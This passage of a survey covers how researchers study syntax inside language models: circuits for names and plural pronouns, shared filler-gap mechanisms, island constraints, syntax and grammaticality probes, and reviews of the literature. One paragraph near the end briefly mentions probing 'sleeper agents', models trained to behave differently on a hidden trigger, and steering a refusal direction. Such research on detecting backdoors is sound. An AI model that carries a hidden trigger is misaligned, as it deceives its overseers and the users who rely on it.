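The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") change where other heads attend. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. The head then copies a mixture of a third set of vectors, the values, weighted by attention. S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries at "to" so that they match the key at "Mary" better than the key at either "John".

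Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, an interchange intervention whose effect can travel only along chosen connections. The replacement prompts had three unrelated names, none repeated. Patching the direct path to the logits showed that three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer) push the output towards the correct name and two (10.7 and 11.10) push it away. The researchers then found the S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries.

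They also tested whether the name movers copy names. For a sample of names, they calculated which words each head would promote if it attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five words in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recovered the same three name movers, and the negative effect of head 10.7, in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

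Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by faithfulness (whether it performs the task as well as the whole model), completeness (whether it includes everything the model uses) and minimality (whether it includes nothing unnecessary). They concluded that the circuit does most of the task, using 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but it failed the hardest of their tests. The backup heads become active only after an ablation, so removing a component can change the mechanism under study. The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Ablating any one of them after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all of them were ablated.

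### Coreference or repeated names

Wang and colleagues also describe the task in grammatical terms, as predicting the name that is not the subject of the last clause. However, the heads they found detect a repeated name. Ruling out the subject and ruling out the repeated name give the same answer on all their prompts, because the subject of the last clause is always the name that occurs twice.

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to", a reader who takes "he" to mean John will answer "Mary". The three-step rule, however, leaves both names as candidates because neither is repeated. Choosing between them requires coreference, and no part of the circuit links a pronoun to a name.

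*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) distinguishes between the descriptions in another way, by repeating the indirect object as well. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice and the rule removes both. If another sentence mentions Mary a third time, a rule that suppresses the most frequent name should produce "John". The correct answer is still "Mary" in both cases, so a model that gives it must be doing something other than following the stated rule.

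The intervention also limits what the circuit can explain about grammar. When Wang and colleagues ablated a head, they replaced its output with an average over prompts from the same template. This preserved information about the prompts' shared grammatical structure, including any information that a recipient should follow "gave a drink to". The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

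### A circuit for "them"

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, study how a model chooses between a singular and a plural pronoun. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can continue with "her" or "them". It cannot make this choice by matching names. To predict "them", it has to treat Mary and her sister as a group.

Experiments on human readers have found that some pairs form a group more easily than others. After "Mary and her dog came to the shop", people find it easier to continue with "she" than with "they". "With" also makes a plural pronoun less likely than "and" does. Dang and colleagues tested for both effects on about 350 prompts. The table gives the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one, as calculated from their regression for pairs that differ in gender:

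| Second member of the pair | "Mary and ..." | "Mary with ..." |
|---|---|---|
| David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

The effects go in the same direction as in people. The result for "bike" is ambiguous, though, because Dang and colleagues deliberately chose verbs that do not suit objects. The model may avoid "them" because people don't wave at bikes, rather than because Mary and the bike fail to form a group. The effect of "with" doesn't have this problem, since the people stay the same.

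For the interventions, they generated 300 prompts ending like "Mary and her sister, he waved at" and 300 with an object such as "her bike", and kept only those plural prompts for which the model did predict the plural pronoun. They copied values from the "bike" run into the "sister" run and measured the percentage change in the probability of "them". They also made prompts in which "with" replaced "and". The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. They describe three kinds of head:

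- Pronoun selection heads (L23H12 and L23H13) attend from the last token to "Mary" and "sister" when the model predicts "them", and mainly to "Mary" in the "bike" prompts.
- Plurality formation heads, of which L17H9 has the strongest effect, attend to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". In the "bike" prompts, L17H9's attention stops at "her", and with "with" it stays on "Mary" and "with".
- A pronoun interpretation head (L13H6) attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John". If "them" follows, it attends from there to the whole phrase. This head accounts for around 25% of the probability difference.

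The head L13H6 resembles the coreference head that Clark and colleagues found in BERT, but here an intervention shows that L13H6 also affects the prediction. How it finds the right antecedent is unknown. It could match gender, use word order or rely on something closer to syntax.

In the pronoun selection heads, the difference in attention between "sister" and "Mary" correlated strongly with the model's preference for the plural pronoun (r = 0.78 and 0.77). These correlations combine the "sister" and "bike" prompts, which differ in both attention and pronoun, so they may be weak evidence of a relationship within each set.

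The signal also takes a different route than in the circuit for names. In GPT-2 small, the decisive signal changes the name movers' queries at the last token. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the pronoun selection heads' queries had no effect, but replacing their keys and values at "sister" strongly lowered the probability of "them", so the information about the group must already be present at "sister".

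This makes the role of L17H9 harder to understand. Dang and colleagues explain it by what the head attends to from the last token, "at". But a head writes its output at the position it attends from, and "at" comes after "sister", so nothing L17H9 gathers there can reach the values at "sister". The measured effect must come from L17H9, or other heads that share its keys and values, acting at an earlier position.

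They found similar attention patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium, and with a second sentence template. They did not try to extract a complete circuit, and they say that the heads involved may not be specific to coreference. A late feed-forward layer also had a strong effect that they did not explain. Their behavioural result is relevant to theories of plural reference because it shows that models trained on text acquire preferences similar to people's. The interventions mostly locate the components involved and do not yet show how a model determines that two people form a group.

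### Do filler-gap constructions share a mechanism?

Many constructions contain a filler-gap dependency like the one in "I know who the man liked", where the filler "who" is understood as the object of "liked" and the gap is the empty position after the verb. Linguists largely agree that these constructions have much in common, but each also has peculiarities, and a model could learn each construction separately.

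Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this on seven constructions, including two types of embedded question. They paired each prompt that has a filler with one that doesn't. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in a corpus of 16,622 English sentences.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Count |
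|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | 308 |
| Main question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | 6 |

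A verb such as "liked" needs an object, such as "him", unless a filler came earlier in the sentence, in which case the model should predict a full stop, a question mark or a word such as "was". Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn a direction that switches between these predictions in one set of constructions, then applied it to another. For example, a direction learned from questions might make the model predict a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked". If it does, the two constructions share an internal variable, such as one that records whether a filler still needs a gap.

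They measured transfer with the log odds-ratio from CausalGym, taking the highest score across the layers at each word. The main model was Pythia-1.4B, and two larger Pythia models gave similar results. In the first experiment, they trained each direction on all the constructions except one. They also varied animacy, so that some prompts used "who" and others "what". The scores below are calculated from their regression:

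| Constructions tested | "who" | "the" | "man" | "liked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training, same animacy | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
| Used in training, other animacy | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
| Left out, same animacy | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| Left out, other animacy | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

At the verb, the direction works almost as well on a construction left out of training as on those included. Changing "who" to "what" weakens it more than switching to the left-out construction does, even within the same constructions. Standard accounts of filler-gap dependencies do not predict this, because animacy does not affect the structure of these dependencies. Part of the loss may come from the output, since the missing object also changes from "him" to "it".

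Transfer to two controls was significantly weaker at every word of the one-clause sentences, which makes a trivial explanation less likely. One control was subject–verb agreement, which also links distant words. The other used transitive and intransitive verbs, which lead to the same outputs as the filler-gap prompts but without a filler.

### What frequency and similarity explain

In a second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained on one construction at a time and drew the results as a network. An arrow runs from construction A to construction B if a direction learned on A has an effect on B above a threshold. They counted the arrows into and out of each construction at different thresholds. A construction with many outgoing arrows is a source, and one with many incoming arrows is a sink.

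Rarer constructions tended to be stronger sinks, and frequent ones had a weak tendency to be sources. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that a model sees frequent constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, and reuses these mechanisms for rarer ones. There were two exceptions: topicalisation is rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common construction but passed little on.

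Similarity may explain these exceptions. Transfer was stronger between constructions that shared a type of filler, a word order, a reason for moving the phrase, or the kind of phrase they were embedded in. The last of these had the largest effect at the verb, where a match raised the score by about 4.1 points over a mismatch. Topicalisation is the only construction that fronts a full phrase such as "the boy", and relative clauses are the only ones attached to a noun. But with seven constructions and several ways to compare them, one can find a distinguishing feature for almost any exception. Training models on text with deliberately altered frequencies would be a stronger test.

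Transfer across clause boundaries was weaker. Boguraev and colleagues applied directions from one-clause sentences to sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", which come before any sign of a second clause. Their effect dropped at "said" and partly recovered by "liked". If the mechanism treated every clause in the same way, the directions should have transferred better.

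The results support the idea that different constructions share structure, at least in these models, but not the idea of a rule that ignores everything except structure. Boguraev and colleagues point out that the models may have learned a noisy version of a human rule, or that the human categories may be fuzzy too, and that they cannot tell from their experiments which explanation is right.

### Three heads that carry the filler

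Different heads could write the same information to the residual stream, so a shared direction there does not have to come from shared components. Kumon and Yanaka therefore swapped the outputs of individual heads and feed-forward blocks, using their own prompts for the same seven constructions. In Pythia-1B, the same three heads (7.5, 7.6 and 9.2) stood out in all seven constructions and in 20 sentences from a natural corpus.

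Their results suggest that feed-forward blocks in the early layers first process the filler at its own position. The three heads then seem to move the information to the verb in the middle layers, and later feed-forward blocks turn it into a prediction. Information about number takes a similar route in agreement. Negative polarity items such as "any" showed no common route across contexts. The important components depended on what made "any" acceptable, and the information moved to the last token earlier after "No" than in other contexts.

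Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP's original pairs, using only those whose two sentences had the same number of tokens. On the filler-gap sets, factors above 1 improved accuracy or left it unchanged, often because it was already near its maximum. This was also true for types of gap that their own prompts did not contain, such as missing subjects.

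Accuracy also improved noticeably on sets that test other phenomena, including negative polarity items, centre embedding and syntactic islands (structures where grammar forbids a gap). On subject–verb agreement, accuracy rose only when a phrase or clause containing an attractor came between the subject and the verb. The heads may therefore help with hierarchical structure in general, somewhat like the features that Marks and colleagues found were shared by two agreement constructions.

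They scaled the corresponding heads in Gemma 3 1B IT and tested the model on HANS, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. Scaling by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and scaling by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. The gain is small and comes from a single run, but it is in the predicted direction on a task quite unlike the original.

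### Islands and the two kinds of "and"

A linguist would expect a full account of filler-gap dependencies to explain where gaps cannot occur. In 1967, John Robert Ross observed that a phrase usually cannot move out of just one of two phrases joined by "and". "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, although its meaning is clear. Linguists call a structure that blocks such movement an island. Yet "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine for most speakers, so the strength of the island depends on the words in it.

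Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared language models with people on 33 such pairs of verb phrases. The human data came from a study by Abigail Fergus and colleagues, in which about 20 people rated each item on a seven-point scale. For the models, the score measures how strongly "what" makes a model expect a gap. With S for surprisal, it is

licensing = [S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(gap | what) − S(gap | that)]

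Here "gap" stands for a token such as a full stop, which shows that no object follows. With invented numbers:

| Text | Surprisal of "it" | Surprisal of a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| I know what she looked down and saw | 8 | 2 |
| I know that she looked down and saw | 3 | 7 |
| I know what she drank whiskey and played | 8 | 7 |
| I know that she drank whiskey and played | 3 | 7 |

The first pair scores (8 − 3) − (2 − 7) = 10, and the second scores (8 − 3) − (7 − 7) = 5. In the second pair, "what" makes "it" less likely but doesn't make a full stop more likely.

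The correlation between this score and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had therefore learned much of the variation between items as well as the general constraint.

Boguraev and Mahowald applied DAS to GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B. They learned directions from ordinary embedded questions such as "I saw what she got", then applied them to the joined verb phrases. The directions worked better on items with higher licensing scores. Boguraev and Mahowald infer that the models use their usual filler-gap mechanism in these sentences and block it to varying degrees. The result is good evidence that acceptable items use the usual mechanism. It is weaker evidence for the blocking, because an intervention can hardly make a model act as if it expects a gap when the source sentence doesn't create that expectation.

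They looked for the block more directly by learning a direction that makes an unacceptable item behave like an acceptable one. They used eight items of each kind, training on six and testing on the other two. The direction ordered the intermediate items roughly by their licensing scores. But it already had some effect at the first verb, before the words so far showed whether the sentence would form an island. A simple classifier given only word vectors for the first verb phrase separated all 16 items, so the direction may partly reflect which verbs tend to appear in each group.

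Finally, Boguraev and Mahowald ran 100,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books through GPT-2 and measured where each fell along one of these directions at "and" in layer 6. Passages such as "crept up and stolen" fell on the acceptable side, and those such as "meat and bread" fell on the unacceptable side. Words such as "to" and "for" also appeared on the acceptable side, and "or" and "nor" on the unacceptable one. They propose that the model represents two kinds of "and", one that links events and one that lists things. Ross had suggested something similar when he derived "went to the store and bought" from "went to the store to buy".

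A simpler possible explanation is that the direction records only what kind of word comes before "and". In the unacceptable examples above, that word is a noun, as in "hates art and" or "drank whiskey and", and the same is true of "meat and bread". In the acceptable example, the word is "down". Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they cannot rule out surface features such as whether the first verb has an object, and they present the two kinds of "and" as a hypothesis to test on people. One such test would compare items that all have a noun before "and" but differ in how closely the events are related.

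These experiments covered only English, although linguists consider this constraint important partly because it seems to hold in so many languages. Work on other languages has started. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studies three grammatical phenomena in multilingual models and uses random labels as one of its controls. In its preliminary test of the models' predictions, accuracy did not vary systematically between language families.

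### Learning from as much text as a child hears

Islands matter in a long dispute about how children learn language. Filler-gap sentences are fairly rare, and children get little evidence about which gaps are impossible, yet all English speakers learn which ones are. Many linguists have concluded that part of this knowledge is innate. A language model with human-like judgments is a possible counterexample, because nobody builds rules about islands into it. But the models in Boguraev and Mahowald's study were trained on far more words than any child hears, as were the Pythia models whose learning Arora and colleagues had followed.

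In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. The training corpus included speech to children, subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. They applied DAS to 19 versions of the model saved during training and tested two constructions: main-clause questions, such as "What did the doctor do", and topicalisation, such as "Actually, the book the author read". Topicalisation is almost absent from speech to children.

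The average log odds-ratio for questions rose from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to about 3 after 10 million, and passed 8 after around 50 million. After 100 million tokens, the scores were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Even with this much less text, the model had learned something that the two constructions share. As in the larger models, matching animacy improved transfer, here by 0.67 points on average. But transfer ran mainly from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what Desai and Nair had predicted and of the pattern in the Pythia models. The difference disappeared with further training, so it may belong to an early stage when the model's knowledge of questions is still tied to particular sentences.

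Desai and Nair argue from the timing that human learners need biases specific to language. Children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months and know them well between the ages of 3 and 5. The model still scored poorly at 10 million tokens, which corresponds to ages 2 to 5, so predicting the next word does not seem to be enough.

The evidence that children learn from less language is stronger than the evidence about why they can. On Desai and Nair's scale, a score of 3 is the bottom of the range for "emerging to moderate" structure, and they set that scale using different models. A DAS score is also hard to compare with an infant's response to a sentence. Children hear intonation, see what people are talking about and take part in conversations, while the model had only text. A learner with those sources might need less language without having any built-in knowledge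 of grammar. Desai and Nair acknowledge the difference in input, but their experiment tests one architecture and doesn't compare it to a model with the biases they propose.

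## Comparing probes with behaviour and with circuits

Probing and circuit studies usually examine different models on different sentences, so it is hard to tell whether their results agree. A few researchers have measured both what a model encodes and how it behaves, and others have tallied the findings of hundreds of studies.

### Do syntax probes predict grammatical behaviour?

If models use syntax trees to choose verbs, we might expect models whose hidden states contain more accurate trees to choose better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were GPT-type models, seven were BERT-type models, and four were versions of T5, which processes its input with one half of the network and generates its output with the other.

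They trained three linear probes on each model:

- The structural probe predicts the distance between words in the dependency tree.
- The orthogonal structural probe does the same, but may only rotate the hidden state and then stretch or shrink each dimension.
- The head-word probe picks the word that governs each word, so it also has to get the direction of the link right.

The training sentences came from the Penn Treebank, with Universal Dependencies trees from an automatic parser. To limit the influence of word meaning, the researchers subtracted each word's starting vector from its hidden state. They generally kept the probe from the layer with the best score, but trained the orthogonal probe only at the structural probe's best layer. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and fitted a line through the 32 models:

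accuracy on BLiMP = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

A slope β₁ of 0.5 would mean that a model with a probe score 10 points higher tends to be 5 points more accurate.

A model with better hidden states in general might score well on both measures even if syntax did not connect them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe for word meaning. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. They trained it at the layers they had chosen for the structural and head-word probes.

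| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

Adjusted R² estimates the share of the variation in accuracy that the probe score accounts for. It corrects for fitting by chance and can fall below zero. None of the three syntax probes' scores was significantly related to accuracy, and one version of the control probe fitted better than all of them.

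The researchers also tested BLiMP's 13 groups of phenomena separately, correcting for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement, the choice between words such as "themselves" and "herself", had a significant relationship with a syntax probe. Adjusted R² was 0.268 for the structural probe and 0.364 for the orthogonal probe, but 0.005 for the head-word probe. For subject–verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, the structural probe's slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

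Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the result for anaphor agreement is a coincidence, because the control probe also predicted one group, irregular forms, with an adjusted R² of 0.299. But the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression only changed the structural probe's slope from 0.165 to 0.168. Such coincidences therefore happen, but the control results don't show that the anaphor agreement result is one of them.

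### The link between subject and verb

A score for the whole tree includes many links that are irrelevant to the model's choice between sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate". Agarwal and colleagues looked for such links in four of BLiMP's hardest sets, two on agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies. For each sentence, they recorded whether the structural probe recovered the link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched in about 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

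Unrelated outcomes could produce a similar figure. If the probe succeeds with probability p and the model with probability q, and the two are independent, then

expected match = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the two outcomes are independent, success rates of p = 0.7 and q = 0.6 give an expected match rate of 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. With both success rates at 0.9, it is 0.82, so on an easy set the outcomes could match most of the time without any connection. A measure that took the success rates into account would be more informative than the match rate alone.

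Another test compared sentences within each model. If an inaccurate tree leads to mistakes, sentences from the pairs a model gets right should have higher tree scores than those from the pairs it gets wrong. The difference was significant in this direction for at least five models in only eight of BLiMP's 67 sets.

### How much the null result rules out

With 32 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level. The structural probe's slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, 10 more points on the probe would go with 3 more points on BLiMP, which could matter when models have similar accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point to this narrow spread of accuracy when they discuss the head-word probe. The structural probe's slopes for binding and negative polarity items were about 0.4, but too uncertain to pass the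 corrected test.

Another limitation is that the layer where a probe scores highest may not be the one whose syntactic information the model uses. In most models, the structural probe worked best on a layer in the first half, but later components might depend on a less accurate version of the tree in another layer.

The test of critical links also has a timing problem in GPT-type models. To recover the link between "prints" and "aggravate", the probe needs the hidden state of "aggravate", which exists only after the model has processed the verb. But the model predicts whether "aggravate" or "aggravates" comes next earlier, from its hidden state at "vase". It could therefore connect the verb to its subject after processing the verb, even if it had failed to predict the right form.

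A correlation across models is also only indirect evidence about how any one of them works. Suppose all 32 models used syntax trees to choose verbs and encoded the trees of BLiMP's short sentences well enough to do so. Their remaining errors might come from rare words or from failing to carry the subject's number forward to the verb. Tree scores would then be unrelated to accuracy even though every model used its trees. A strong correlation would not have shown that the models used their trees either, since both measures might improve with training.

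Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so their null result is compatible with experiments that did, such as Ravfogel and colleagues' work on clause boundaries in BERT. Their regression does show that a syntax probe's score is a poor predictor of which model will do better on BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that researchers should continue to judge syntactic knowledge by tests of behaviour.

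### Probing for grammaticality itself

Tests of behaviour also have a weakness, because sentence probability depends on more than grammar. The ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table" may well be more probable than a long grammatical sentence about an unusual event, because it is short, its meaning is ordinary and its mistake is common. Minimal pairs remove many such differences, but they test only whether a model prefers one sentence to a close alternative.

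Two papers from 2026 test whether hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their difference-in-means probe, θ, is the vector from the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences to that of grammatical ones. After centring the hidden states, they classified a sentence with state x as grammatical if θ·x > 0. They counted a probe as successful if it beat probes with shuffled labels both significantly and by at least 5 percentage points. Fitted to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, the probe succeeded on 13.4% of BLiMP's sets for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

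In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and a damaged copy of each, without using linguists' judgments. They made the damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. A language model classified about 94% of a sample of these copies as ungrammatical. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP, SyntaxGym and a third English collection, CoLA, better than sentence probability did. The researchers tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

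### Separating grammar from probability

Such a probe might have learned only to recognise probable sentences. Li and Kim tested this by making probability misleading in the training data. They took the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the available sentences and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should have done no better than chance on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model.

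Wang and colleagues compared probe scores directly with sentence probabilities and found rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on the model and test set. Probability was also better than the probe at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical. This is expected if the probe measures grammar, but its training on scrambled text also provided little signal about plausibility. The hidden states did contain information about probability, since a linear regression on them could recover 51% to 73% of its variation.

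Li and Kim found a partial overlap between grammaticality and other properties that make a sentence acceptable, such as plausibility and truth. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on 11.2% of tests of these other properties, compared with 55.9% of tests on grammar. They then removed the part shared with these properties from each grammaticality probe, using the same projection that amnesic probing applies to hidden states, and the probes worked about as well as before. Removing what the probes shared with other grammaticality probes made them fail, which shows that the projection was effective.

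### Transfer across phenomena and languages

Li and Kim also fitted probes to one BLiMP set at a time and tested them on 40 sets. Leaving out tests on the same phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 percentage points. However, accuracy was 6.6 points higher when probes were tested on the phenomenon they were fitted to. The probes found no difference at the word before an error, but often found one at the error itself.

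Wang and colleagues applied their English-trained probe to six other languages. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, the model with the largest improvements over probability. The first six rows show the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, where guessing gives 0.50. The last two rows compare only the two sentences in each minimal pair.

| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
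|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Dutch, minimal pairs | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Chinese, minimal pairs | 0.62 | 0.75 |

For Dutch, the probe does better on unmatched sentences but slightly worse on minimal pairs, whose sentences share most of the features that would otherwise distort their probabilities. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English one. Li and Kim found that transfer from English worked nearly as well as training in the same language for two Llama models, but success rates dropped sharply for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

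Li and Kim's probes were unreliable on single sentences. In the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes also don't show how a model detects an error. Li and Kim suggest testing whether a syntax probe also fails to recover a tree from sentences on the ungrammatical side of the boundary, which would connect their results to the older probing work.

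### A distinction that a circuit search could miss

Both grammaticality probes usually use the hidden state at the final punctuation mark, after the model has read the whole sentence. Sentence probability instead combines the predictions the model made before reading each word. The final hidden state may therefore encode an error even if the model did not give the wrong word a low probability.

Li and Kim compared the probe with output probability on BLiMP's minimal pairs. Probability was ahead by as much as 13.4 points in some models and the probe by as much as 6.9 in others, and the probe tended to lead in larger models. Each measure also did better on certain sets in nearly every model. Li and Kim infer that grammatical information in the hidden states does not always reach the output probabilities, so tests of behaviour can underestimate what a model encodes.

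Circuit analysis usually keeps only the components that affect a chosen difference in output, such as the preference for "are" over "is". If a model marks a sentence as ungrammatical only at the full stop, the components that do this cannot affect the earlier choice of verb, so a search based on that choice would miss them. But neither paper tested whether the models use the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It might help them predict what follows a badly written sentence, or it might have no effect on their output.

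### What the systematic reviews count

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews studies of syntax in transformers, including those that tested only behaviour. López-Otal and colleagues cover more areas of linguistics but include only studies that examine models' internals without training the models further.

| | López-Otal and colleagues | Graichen and colleagues |
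|---|---|---|
| Studies | 160 | 337 |
| End of search | October 2024 | July 2025 |
| Studies that use probes | About three-quarters | 147 |
| Studies that include English | 91% | 91% |
| Studies of English only | 64% | 69% |
| BERT and its variants | Most studies | 58% of results |

Graichen and colleagues classify 140 studies as mechanistic, meaning that the studies examine a model's internal components or dynamics. Some of these also use probes, so they count as both mechanistic and probing studies. According to the studies' own conclusions, 85% of the probing studies recovered syntactic information, and 79% of the mechanistic studies found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

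The similar percentages do not mean that the two methods are equally reliable. A probing study succeeds if it recovers a property, while a mechanistic study may have to show that changing a component changes the output. Journals and conferences may also favour positive results. The methods have often been applied to different models, too. BERT dominates the earlier literature, while most circuits traced so far are in GPT-type models. Only 13% of the studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues compare the two types of model, so differences between methods may partly be due to differences between models.

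On BLiMP, median accuracy is above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for binding, negative polarity items and islands. Probing studies, however, report success about equally often across phenomena. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion. The evidence is coarse because the review records only whether a study succeeded, failed or had mixed results. Probes could be much less accurate on one phenomenon than on another, and the studies of both could still be recorded as successes.

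Graichen and colleagues could not make a similar comparison of mechanisms because, once they divided the mechanistic studies by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied. Most of these studies concern syntax in a narrow sense, and few cover phenomena that also involve meaning, such as coreference and ellipsis. Only 19% of studies use interventions, which limits what the literature can establish about whether models use the grammatical information they encode.

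### What different purposes require

Probes remain common even in mechanistic research, where Graichen and colleagues list them as one of the two most frequent techniques. Depending on the probe's purpose, a researcher may need to know more or less about whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

A probe that works reliably on new text may be enough to detect a property. Wang and colleagues' probe can rank sentences by grammaticality whether or not the language model ever uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an example from safety research. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) probed "sleeper agents", models trained to behave differently when their input contains a trigger. They compared hidden states with and without the trigger. Such a probe can be useful without an explanation of how the model produces the hidden behaviour, but it needs retesting whenever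 the model changes. According to the survey, a probe trained at one checkpoint becomes less accurate at another, and this can happen even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

Predicting failures is more demanding, because the detected property must be related to the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of tree scores within each model in effect tested whether a poor tree predicts a wrong answer, and for most sets it did not. Giulianelli and colleagues' probes for number were better predictors, as they often became less accurate before an LSTM chose the wrong verb. A correlation like this can be enough to predict errors on familiar kinds of sentence, but knowing how the model uses the property helps to judge whether the correlation will hold for new ones.

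A researcher who wants to edit behaviour needs evidence that changing the property changes the output. One method, steering, pushes the hidden state along a direction, much as Ferrando and Costa-jussà pushed a head's output in Gemma. The direction can be a probe's weight vector or a difference in means. In a 2024 study of how chatbots refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues searched across layers and token positions for the direction that worked best as an intervention. A successful intervention is evidence of causal influence, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that it may affect several features at once, work through a route the model does not normally use, or fail on other kinds of text. Probe accuracy alone would be a poor guide to where to intervene, since Lasri and colleagues could still decode number at the subject's position in late layers of BERT that no longer used it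 there.

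## Whether the evidence can single out one algorithm

Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a language model uses for English agreement, so researchers cannot check whether their methods find the right one. With an artificial language, they know every rule that produced the text and at least one procedure that can process it. They can then look inside a trained model for the quantities this procedure computes. If the network is also very small, they can list every possible circuit and see how many pass the usual tests.

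### A grammar and a parsing algorithm

A context-free grammar consists of rules that rewrite a symbol as other symbols or words, regardless of what surrounds it. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each symbol add up to 1. The invented grammar below covers "rusty cabinet keys", which can mean keys to a rusty cabinet or rusty keys to a cabinet. P stands for phrase, A for adjective and N for noun.

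| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| P → A P | 0.3 |
| P → P N | 0.3 |
| P → N N | 0.3 |
| P → A N | 0.1 |
| A → rusty | 1 |
| N → cabinet | 0.5 |
| N → keys | 0.5 |

The inside-outside algorithm calculates how likely it is that a group of neighbouring words forms a phrase. It starts with inside probabilities. The inside probability α(X, i, j) is the probability that symbol X expands into exactly the words from i to j. For a single word, it is the probability of the rule that produces the word. For a longer span, the algorithm adds up all the rules and all the places k at which the span could divide:

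α(X, i, j) = Σ Pr(X → Y Z) · α(Y, i, k) · α(Z, k + 1, j)

For the three-word string, this gives:

- "rusty cabinet": 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- "cabinet keys": 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075
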